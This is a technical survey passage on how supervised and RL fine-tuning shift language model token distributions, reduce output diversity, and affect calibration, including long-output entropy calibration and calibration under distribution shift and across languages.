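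Different answers might still be equally good, so the more useful test is whether the few changed tokens affect accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* tested this by swapping tokens between models. The starting model wrote an answer while the researchers tracked its divergence from the RL model. Whenever the divergence passed a threshold, they drew the next token from the RL model and then let the starting model continue. They also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting the starting model's tokens into the RL model's answers. The table counts only the swaps that changed the token, per answer:

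| RL method and exam | RL tokens inserted | Starting model's accuracy | Starting-model tokens inserted | RL model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
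| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% → under 4.5% |

Replacing a few percent of the tokens was enough to recover nearly all of RL's benefit, or to remove it. In one case the mixture scored slightly higher than the RL model alone, 14% against 12.7%, but this may be chance because each year's exam has only 30 problems. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, which suggests that the benefit depends on many tokens rather than one or two.

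The swapped-in tokens usually looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced, but they led the models into different lines of reasoning. For this kind of task, the share of shifted tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much fine-tuning has changed what a model can do.

The results suggest that the starting model could already carry out most of the steps between the replaced tokens, much as Lin and colleagues' untuned models could write good answers when given a few examples. The experiment does not show that the starting model could have reached the right answers with just a few lucky guesses, because the RL model had to be available at every position, both to identify where the two models differed and to supply the replacement. Where to intervene is part of what the RL model learned in training.

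Accuracy can also fall even when fine-tuning heavily shifts only a small share of tokens. *ADEPT* reports that ordinary medical training lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.9 to 6.2 points across four models, though its token analysis found only 5.6% of tokens heavily shifted on that test.

### Loss of diversity after supervised fine-tuning

Base rank also doesn't measure how much the distribution narrows at positions where the top token stays the same. *Sparse but Critical* found this narrowing after SFT. The tuned model differed substantially from the starting model mainly where the starting model was unsure, and at those positions the tuned model's entropy was much lower than the starting model's.

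A modest fall in entropy at each position can remove a lot of variety from whole answers. The exponential of entropy gives the effective number of options, which is how many equally likely options would have the same entropy. In the tablet example, fine-tuning reduces this number from about 2.2 to 1.5. If an answer contained ten independent choices like this one, the effective number of different answers would fall from about 3,000 to 43. A user who asked for several drafts would see many more near-duplicates.

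The training objective makes some narrowing likely. Most requests have many good answers, but an SFT dataset usually contains only one for each, and log loss penalizes probability placed on any alternative. Several passes over the data strengthen the effect, as with the repeated leaflet. But narrowing can also be accurate. If the pharmacy's leaflets use "daily" 90% of the time, a model that writes "daily" 90% of the time has learned their style correctly.

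Log loss on held-out examples can help show whether a model has only memorized its training examples. In one SFT run in *The Imitation Game*, training loss ended at 0.38 and held-out loss at 0.39, so the model had apparently not just memorized. This test was probably easy, though. The researchers wrote about 20 versions of each puzzle, and if they split the data at random, the held-out set would contain close variants of the training puzzles.

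The measured fall in entropy may also overstate the loss. The researchers compared the two models on text written by the SFT model, which they note may make the starting model look more uncertain. A fairer test would have each model answer the same questions and count how many different answers each gives, separating differences in wording from differences in substance.

RL can also narrow a model's outputs, depending on the training settings. In *Sparse but Critical*, a 7-billion-parameter model had low entropy at the positions that changed most after training with the usual 20% limit on probability increases, and higher entropy with a 28% limit. *SPS* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the squeezing effect, in which penalizing an unlikely wrong answer moves probability towards the answer the model already favoured, whether or not that answer is correct.

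## Why are pretrained models often well calibrated, and where does that stop?

The pretraining objective doesn't measure whether an answer is right, yet pretrained models are often well calibrated. Researchers have known this for some time about multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it also holds for semantic confidence, the fraction of a model's sampled answers that have the most common meaning. This is more surprising, because the model never outputs that number and isn't trained to get it right. Their proposed explanation also predicts where calibration should fail.

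### Poor calibration means avoidable log loss

Suppose a model answers trivia questions. On the questions where it has 70% confidence in its top answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the confidence to 60% on all of those questions would reduce the log loss by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question}$$

The adjustment is a simple rule that a model can apply without knowing which answers are wrong. Pretraining optimizes a model for low log loss, so a well-trained model should already have made this adjustment.

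The argument comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which first proves that a model making yes/no predictions is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule that replaces one predicted probability with another can lower its expected loss. If the model is calibrated, "yes" is the outcome in 70% of the cases where it predicts 0.70, and no other single number would do better on those cases. If it is not calibrated, replacing its prediction with the true frequency lowers the loss. The proof works for log loss, squared error and any other strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability.

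A calibrated model can still be a poor one. For example, a model that is right 72% of the time is calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.72. Giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones would lower its log loss, but replacing 0.72 with another fixed number would not. Calibration means only that this second kind of change can't lower the loss, which is why researchers call the property local loss optimality.

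Minimizing log loss does not guarantee calibration, however, because the model must also be able to make the adjustment that would correct its confidence. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. In their example, half the cases are "no", with input values spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with values spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two outcomes are equally likely, so the correct probability is 0.5 throughout. The best S-shaped curve passes through 0.5 only at the midpoint, so its predictions are wrong everywhere else in that range. Large neural networks are much more flexible, and a few extra layers could make almost any smooth adjustment to the confidence. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect that no simple adjustment of this kind would further improve a well-trained network.

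The loss also has to be low on new data. Older image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fit every example, and the training loss kept falling even when the loss on new images was rising. Many were badly overconfident. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. Fine-tuning for several passes over a small dataset is more like how the image classifiers were trained.

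### The equivalence for whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the proof to answers of any length. Let $p(z\mid x)$ be the probability that the model answers question $x$ with the string $z$. Group the strings by meaning, and let $k^\star$ be the most probable meaning and $v$ its total probability, which is the semantic confidence. Now consider adjusted models of the form

$$p_\tau(z\mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(v)} & \text{if } z \text{ means } k^\star\\ p(z\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

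where $\tau$ is any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. In the trivia example, $\tau(0.7)$ would be about −0.44, which multiplies the probability of every string with the top meaning by 0.64 before rescaling.

Their theorem states that the model is perfectly calibrated in its semantic confidence on a set of questions $D$ if and only if, for every $\tau$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[-\ln p(y\mid x)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[-\ln p_\tau(y\mid x)\right]$$

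where $y$ is the reference answer. The proof looks at how the log loss changes as one begins to apply an adjustment. Its initial slope is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\tau(v)\,\bigl(v - \mathbf{1}[y \text{ means } k^\star]\bigr)\right]$$

The inner bracket is a predicted probability minus a target, the same form as the gradient in a training step. Calibration means the bracket averages zero at every confidence level, so the slope is zero for every $\tau$. Log loss is convex in the logits, so a zero slope means the loss is already at its minimum. If calibration fails at some level, a $\tau$ that acts only on that level has a nonzero slope, and a small step in the right direction lowers the loss.

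They also prove a version for models that are only roughly calibrated. If $c$ is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, the best such adjustment would reduce the log loss by at least $2c^2$ and at most $4c$. For a gap of 10 points, the reduction is at least 0.02 nats per question, close to the 0.023 above. For a gap of one point, it may be as small as 0.0002 nats, so training may leave the gap in place. We should therefore expect pretrained models to be close to calibrated, with small errors remaining.

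### Would training find the adjustment?

The equivalence is a theorem, but the rest of the explanation assumes that pretraining has already made every loss-lowering adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. "Easy" here means that one could teach it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Related work by Błasiok and others gives partial support, proving in 2024 that if small networks can represent an adjustment, it would barely improve the best network of a slightly larger size. Real training might not find that best network, though. The assumption seems plausible to me for large models, partly because it doesn't require the model to be close to the best possible predictor.

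The next question is whether adjusting semantic confidence is easy for a language model. The model cannot rescale whole answers directly. It has to change the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first one. For example, suppose a model answers "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital with 70% confidence, and we want to lower this to 60%:

| First token | Probability | Chance that the answer ends up as Canberra | Multiplier | New probability |
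|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| It's | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

After "It's", the same rule lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.70 to 0.60, so the total comes to 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.60. The multiplier in the fourth column is

$$1 + \left(e^{\tau(v)} - 1\right) g$$

where $g$ is the probability in the third column. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this formula is exact up to rescaling, so a very small circuit could make the adjustment if it had $v$ and $g$. They have not proved that a model will learn to do this during training.

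Under the formula, the model has to estimate, before it writes anything, how likely its answer is to end up with each meaning, but it doesn't have to know which answer is right. This is probably easy for a short factual question, since the model can settle on Canberra without deciding how to phrase it. The argument covers only confidence in the top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible meanings would require a far larger family of adjustments, which, according to the paper, a model is unlikely to learn.

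They tested this condition on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. For each problem, they sampled 50 responses from a pretrained Qwen2.5 model and extracted the final answers. They then used LoRA to train the model to give those answers immediately, including the wrong ones. On 2,000 held-out problems, they measured the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the LoRA version's predictions. They repeated this for five model sizes and three answer styles. The original model was well calibrated where the KL divergence was low. Divergence was high and calibration was poor when the model reasoned before answering, and also when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

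This is encouraging because the training used only the model's own answers and still indicated where calibration would fail. But there were only 15 cases, all from one model family and one set of problems, and most of the contrast was between answering with and without reasoning.

### What the tests found

The main experiment included more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. It used four sets of open-ended questions:

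- GSM8K
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-level mathematics problems
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because OpenAI's models found them hard

The models answered up to 10,000 questions from each set, and every prompt included five worked examples. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common one was right. Fifty samples give a rough estimate of confidence on a single question, typically off by about 6 points if the true figure is 70%. Averages over thousands of questions are more reliable.

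| Model | Style of answer | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | word or phrase | yes | nearly always well calibrated |
| Pretrained | full sentence | yes | nearly always well calibrated |
| Pretrained | reasoning first (mathematics only) | no | underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | word, phrase or sentence | no | often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | reasoning first (mathematics only) | no | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

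Among pretrained models that answered directly, calibration had no clear relationship with accuracy. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got many more questions wrong. Earlier studies using multiple-choice questions found that larger models were better calibrated, so the effect of size may depend on how researchers measure confidence.

The instruction-tuned models differ from the pretrained ones in many ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from one lineage: the pretrained Mistral-7B, a version instruction-tuned with SFT, and a version further tuned with DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT minimizes log loss, as pretraining does, while DPO and RL optimize other objectives, so the proof no longer applies. The theory does not imply that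 calibration must fail after DPO or RL, and explaining why these methods tend to produce overconfidence requires looking at their rewards. Because the comparison covers only one lineage, it also cannot separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the particular data and training settings.

SFT had less favourable results in a second model lineage. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo2-7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after a final stage of RL with automatically checked answers. All three checkpoints were worse calibrated than the pretrained model. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were also worse calibrated than their pretrained versions, and *SupportCal* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical multiple-choice questions.

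The two studies measure confidence differently, which may explain part of their disagreement about SFT. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so predictable words can raise the score even when the fact is in doubt. To compare the models on identical text, they also averaged the pretrained model's token probabilities on the final Olmo2 model's answers. On TriviaQA, the pretrained model's ECE was 0.027, against 0.212 for the final model, so the wording cannot account for the whole gap. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the pretrained model's ECE was 0.230, which was better than the final model's 0.440 but still poorly calibrated by this measure.

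### Reasoning before the answer

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Pretrained models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident on the same problems when they reasoned first. The theory predicts this, because a model usually can't predict which answer it will reach until it has worked through the problem. Reasoning is useful for the same reason, since it lets the model find answers it could not have produced immediately.

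The underconfidence partly reflects how the study defines confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, while the other 20 reach different wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but the model's semantic confidence in it is only 60%. Across many problems like this, the most common answer will be right nearly 100% of the time at a confidence of about 60%. That 60% is a fair estimate for a user who takes one answer at random, but much too low for one who takes a majority vote.

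### The test questions must resemble the pretraining data

The equivalence links calibration on a set of questions to log loss on that same set, but models aren't pretrained only on trivia questions. The explanation therefore assumes that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, so that the model behaves as if it had been trained on them.

The size of that part matters because pretraining minimizes the average loss over all training examples. In the trivia example, correcting a 10-point error lowered the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. If one in a million training examples were such questions, the correction would lower the average loss by only about 0.00000002 nats per example. Training might never make such a small improvement unless the correction also helped on more common questions.

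The model must also be able to distinguish different kinds of question. If it were 10 points overconfident on trivia and 10 points underconfident on arithmetic, it could look calibrated on a mixture of the two, but it could correct both errors only by distinguishing trivia from arithmetic. This is probably easy for the four sets of questions in the study, which look quite different from one another.

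Even on familiar questions, a model with low log loss is calibrated to what people write, and what they write may be false. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most web pages on the subject say that people use only 10% of their brains, a model that predicts web pages well will give that answer with high confidence. They expect calibration to fail on such questions, which they count as outside the distribution their theory covers.

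The experiments offer only limited evidence on how similar the questions have to be. TriviaQA and GSM8K had been public for years when developers trained most of these models, so the pretraining data may well include the questions or close variants. The good results on SimpleQA are more reassuring, since its questions are newer and deliberately difficult. Still, all four sets consist of ordinary questions with short answers, so we need separate tests to learn whether calibration holds on unfamiliar text.

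### Uncertainty grows over long outputs

Pretrained models are much less well calibrated when they write at length. For a whole essay or program there is usually no single right answer, so researchers need a different definition. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on text written by people:

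$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim \hat p}\left[-\ln \hat p(\hat y)\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^{*}}\left[-\ln \hat p(y)\right]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model and $p^{*}$ is the distribution of human text. The left side is how uncertain the model is as it writes, and the right side is how poorly it predicts what people write. In the tablet example, the starting model has an entropy of 0.80 nats but a log loss of 0.50 on the pharmacy's leaflets, so it is too uncertain there. For the tuned model both figures are 0.38. Matching these two averages is a weaker requirement than ordinary calibration because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

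*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) first reported that models fail this test. Their entropy per token rises as they generate more text, while that of human text stays roughly steady. In one well-known model of the time, it rose from 23.7 to 61.2. These numbers must be perplexities, which are exponentials of entropy, because 61 nats per token is impossible with an ordinary vocabulary. The entropy itself therefore rose by about 0.95 nats.

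The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. During training, the model always predicts the next token of a real text. When it generates, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. An odd word makes the context less like anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse. Cao and colleagues cite a bound from the 2019 paper on how bad this can get. If the model's KL divergence from human text is $\varepsilon$, its entropy at step $t$ can differ from its log loss by as much as

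$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$$

An error of $\varepsilon$ per step adds up to roughly $\varepsilon t$ over $t$ steps, and the square root comes from a standard inequality relating KL divergence to differences in probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t = 400$, the bound is about 2 nats. A model can therefore predict human text almost perfectly one token at a time and still go badly wrong after a few hundred tokens.

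Two nats would be a large error. Cao and colleagues print some of Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Those with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token read well, those near 5 are incoherent, and those below 1 are repetitive or copied from the training data. But the bound describes the worst case, and most models do better.

### Rare tokens and the effect of scale

Cao and colleagues study whether larger models would solve the problem, starting with a simplified model of text generation. The model counts the tokens in a training set of $m$ tokens and then samples from what it has seen. If it produces a token it saw only once, it derails, and every later token comes from a distribution with much higher entropy. If the chance of derailing is 1 in 10,000 at each step and the derailed distribution has 3 nats more entropy, the average entropy at step 400 is about 0.12 nats too high.

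How quickly more training data reduces this risk depends on how common rare tokens are. In human language, the frequency of a word falls roughly as a power of its rank, so that the $i$-th most common word has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. The chance of producing a token seen only once then scales as

$$m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the risk by a little over half. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, it cuts the risk by less than a fifth, because a larger training set also introduces many new rare words. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, more data hardly helps.

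They then measured entropy calibration in 19 pretrained models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories from Reddit, and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The table compares the predicted exponents with the measured ones. An exponent of −0.33 means the error is proportional to size raised to the power −0.33.

| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
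|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Larger models accumulated errors almost as fast as smaller ones on ordinary text. Reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times the scale for ordinary text, with a scaling exponent of −0.10, and about a thousand times the scale for code, with an exponent of −0.33.

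The measurements broadly agree with the theory, but three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship, especially since two of them behave almost identically. The formula also strictly requires $\alpha$ to be above 1, which rules out the Wikipedia figure. The theory is about the amount of training data, while the experiment compares models by their number of parameters. Developers often increase both together, but they also change what goes into the data. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improved faster because their developers finished pretraining on cleaner, less varied text. They could not check this because most of those developers have not published their training data.

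### Coherent text at the cost of higher log loss

People nevertheless use language models to write long, coherent documents, usually by making the model less random. One common method is to lower the temperature $T$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so that likely tokens become likelier. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text, because the model gave too little probability to some of what people write. The temperature that made entropy match log loss was similar for small and large models, as expected if they accumulate errors at similar rates.

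In the tablet example, general text follows the starting model's probabilities. Applying a temperature of 0.8 lowers the model's entropy from 0.80 to 0.68 nats but raises its log loss on that text from 0.80 to 0.82 nats.

Instruction tuning had a similar effect. In Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, the tuned models had lower entropy than the pretrained ones and higher log loss on the same human text. The change was greater in the larger Qwen2.5 models, and the largest had entropy below their log loss after tuning, which means they were overconfident in this sense. The pattern across sizes did not hold in every family. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to make entropy calibration worse, though the authors suspect a fault in how their software handled that model's tokens.

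It is unclear how much of the increase in log loss reflects a real loss of variety. Developers tune these models to answer requests, but the models were tested on continuing encyclopedia articles, stories and code, so some of the increase may come from the unfamiliar task. A controlled comparison would tune one pretrained model on several datasets and test each version on both tasks.

The trade-off between coherence and variety is avoidable in principle. If a model's entropy is above its log loss, both would fall if we applied a slightly lower temperature to the probability of a whole text instead of to each token separately. This is another case of local loss optimality, in which poor entropy calibration means that some adjustment would lower the log loss. Pretraining evidently fails to make this adjustment, probably because applying it one token at a time would require the model to predict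 how much uncertainty each possible token will lead to later in the text. That is much harder than predicting its own answer to a trivia question.

Cao and colleagues prove that, given accurate predictors of this future entropy, an approximate version would improve entropy calibration without raising log loss. It lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to confused text. However, it needs a separate predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary, so it is impractical.

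## Is confidence less reliable on text far from the training data?

Confidence is usually less reliable on text far from the training data, but not always. A model tends to be less accurate on such text, and its confidence tends to fall by less than its accuracy. But calibration sometimes survives a large shift in the text or worsens after a small one. Researchers isolate the effect of distance by keeping the model fixed and changing only the test text.

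### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose a model answers questions from two distributions, $P$ and $Q$. As before, $c$ is its confidence in an answer, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference $c-y$ lies between −1 and 1, and its average is the model's overconfidence (or underconfidence, if the average is negative).

The most this average can change depends on the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, which is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. Moving probability from a case where $c-y$ is −1 to a case where it is 1 changes the average by twice the amount moved, and no other move has a larger effect. Therefore

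$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_Q[c-y]-\mathbb{E}_P[c-y]\,\bigr| \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

The second step is Pinsker's inequality, which *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (2021) gives as $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. ECE reverses the sign of $c-y$ in bins where the model is underconfident, but the result still lies between −1 and 1, so the same limit applies.

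A KL divergence of 0.02 nats gives a limit of √0.04, or 0.20, so a model that is calibrated on $P$ could be up to 20 percentage points overconfident on $Q$. At 0.5 nats or more, the limit is at least 100 points, and the bound guarantees nothing because no model can be off by more than that.

These distances are between whole questions with their answers, and KL adds up over tokens. If two sources of questions differ by 0.02 nats per token, a 25-token question brings the total to 0.5 nats. For most pairs of text sources that a reader would call different, the total is probably well above 0.5.

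Calibration can also get substantially worse when the two distributions are close. Suppose a model is calibrated at 70% confidence on $P$ but is right only 60% of the time at that confidence on $Q$. This is the same error as in the earlier trivia example, but the distributions can differ by as little as 0.023 nats. At that distance, the bound allows a gap of up to 21 points, and the actual gap is 10.

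### Why equal distances can have different effects

The actual change may be anywhere below the bound. Suppose half the questions in $P$ are easy and half are hard, while $Q$ contains only the hard ones. Two models both get 90% of the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones. The total variation distance is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats, so the bound guarantees nothing about either model.

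| | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | ECE on $P$ | ECE on $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |

Both models have the same accuracy throughout and are calibrated on $P$. Model A remains calibrated on $Q$ because its confidence reflects how hard each question is. Model B's errors cancel on $P$, as in the earlier mixture of trivia and arithmetic, but not on $Q$. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) states more generally that a model that has learned the true relationship between inputs and labels is calibrated on both distributions, as long as that relationship is the same in both.

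Bounds on accuracy are loose for a similar reason. According to *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020), the simplest bound on a classifier's error in a new domain is too pessimistic because it allows for errors anywhere, including where the new domain puts most of its probability. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives an example in which $P$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $Q$ is uniform between 0 and ½. The total variation distance is again 0.5, but a classifier's error rate can at most double, from 1% to 2% for example. Calibration error can more than double, because errors that cancelled on $P$ may not cancel on $Q$.

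It is more useful to know which questions have become more common. Researchers express this as an importance weight, $q(x)/p(x)$, for each question $x$. In the example, hard questions have a weight of 2 and easy ones a weight of 0. Weighting Model B's results on $P$ this way reveals the 15-point gap before anyone has checked an answer from $Q$. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses such weights to derive an upper bound on calibration error in the new domain.

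*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out two conditions for the method. The right answers must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of question in the new data. A new guideline that changes the recommended dose of a tablet would break the first condition, even if the questions were worded identically. Questions in a language absent from the old data would break the second.

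The direction of a shift also matters, even though total variation is the same in both directions. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) tested a rule that lets a model answer only when the expected error rate is below a target. When the researchers set the rule on the easier of two datasets and applied it to the harder one, two of the models answered too often, with error rates several times the target. In the reverse direction, they answered less often than the target allowed. A third model, which was about equally accurate on both datasets, stayed close to the target in both directions.

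### Experiments from 2019 to 2023

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of confidence under dataset shift. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths, and found that accuracy and calibration both worsened as the strength increased. Across the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an ordinary classifier had a median ECE of 12.7%, and the middle half of the versions had ECEs between 5.7% and 28.8%. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 55% for classifiers trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

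Ovadia and colleagues also trained a small text classifier on ten newsgroup topics. With most methods, the classifier was, as expected, most certain on those topics, less certain on messages from ten other newsgroups, and least certain on text from an unrelated corpus. But this cannot test calibration, because none of the ten labels was right for the unfamiliar text.

These classifiers had little or no pretraining, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later evidence that larger models and pretraining corpora tend to improve calibration under shift. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested two early pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each on one dataset and tested it on that dataset and on another with the same task. The results for RoBERTa were:

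| Task | Datasets | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | SNLI → MNLI | 91.2% → 78.8% | 1.9% → 3.6% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Quora → Twitter | 91.1% → 86.7% | 2.3% → 9.6% |
| Which continuation is most plausible? | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 82.5% → 41.7% | 1.8% → 11.9% |

Calibration worsened every time, but not in proportion to the drop in accuracy. Moving from Quora to Twitter lowered accuracy by 4 points and raised ECE by 7 points, while moving from SNLI to MNLI lowered accuracy by 12 points and raised ECE by less than 2.

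Desai and Durrett suggest that the degree of shift may be closely related to the temperature that best corrects the model's confidence, which was 1.25 for MNLI and about 2.8 for the other two. They did not measure the shift. The best temperature is calculated from the model's errors on the new dataset, so it measures the model's overconfidence and can't also serve as a measure of distance. The HellaSWAG result is also harder to interpret because the dataset's designers chose examples that exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models.

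A fine-tuned model can also be poorly calibrated on text like its training data. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared a fine-tuned BERT with a simpler network on 15 newsgroup topics. On new messages about the same topics, BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5% against 4.0%. It was also highly confident on messages from five topics it had not been trained on, so every label it could choose was wrong.

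He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, also tested RoBERTa before fine-tuning. RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in masked tokens, so they masked 15% of the tokens in seven datasets and compared the model's confidence in its predictions with its accuracy. ECE was 3.9% on Wikipedia text from the pretraining corpus. The model was slightly better calibrated on SNLI (3.0%) and MNLI (2.7%), although these datasets were new to it and differ from Wikipedia in style and purpose. ECE was highest on Twitter, at 7.5%, and averaged 4.3% over all seven datasets.

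He and colleagues then fine-tuned every weight of the model on the three tasks in the table above. ECE was between 1.4% and 2.4% on the datasets used for fine-tuning, but between 4.1% and 10.1% on the unfamiliar ones. The model tuned to compare Quora questions was also nearly 100% confident on Wikipedia text, for which the task makes no sense. These figures can't be compared directly with those from before fine-tuning, because choosing a label differs from filling in a word. But they suggest that unfamiliar text alone was not enough to make the model overconfident, and that fine-tuning contributed.

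### Differences between subjects

Most pretraining data is secret, so recent studies seldom measure how far a test is from it. They either use a stand-in, such as the number of web pages in a language, or assume that a rare language or specialist subject is far from the pretraining data.

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, and tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after SFT. For each model, they calculated the correlation between average accuracy and average confidence across the benchmarks in a category. The correlation was about 0.8 for science, −0.1 for commonsense reasoning and −0.2 for semantic tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The pattern was much the same before and after SFT.

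Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the knowledge from pretraining matches the task. They also conclude that on commonsense questions the models tend to be more confident when they are wrong, but a correlation between benchmark averages cannot show this. Confidence could perfectly separate right from wrong answers within every benchmark and still have no relationship with accuracy across benchmarks. And a model that is 30 points overconfident on every benchmark would have a correlation of 1. With only seven commonsense and five semantic benchmarks, correlations as small as −0.1 and −0.2 are also hard to distinguish from zero.

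Changing the pretraining data is a more direct test. Fan and colleagues compared general web text with web text filtered for educational content, which is presumably closer to science questions. The educational text raised science accuracy by 2.1 points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one, but slightly weakened the correlation between confidence and accuracy. On natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), the smaller model's accuracy rose by 5 points while its correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the correlation rose by 0.16. There were only four inference benchmarks, so a change in one or two could explain these swings. Fan and colleagues did not measure how far apart any of the texts were, and their results give little reason to think that closer pretraining data automatically makes confidence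 more reliable.

Studies of specialist subjects often lack a comparison with everyday questions. For example, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found poor verbal confidence in instruction-tuned models that gave long answers to scientific questions. Without the same test on everyday questions, we can't tell whether the subject, the answer length or the instruction tuning was responsible.

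### Rare languages

Languages offer a better comparison, because researchers can ask the same question in each one. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model families on translated exam questions in 15 languages and reading questions in 122. On the exam questions, Llama 3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages, while its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 41.5%.

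They used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as a stand-in for its amount of pretraining text. On the reading questions, languages with a larger share tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, with a rank correlation of −0.59. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect only that Llama 3 answers more accurately in common languages.

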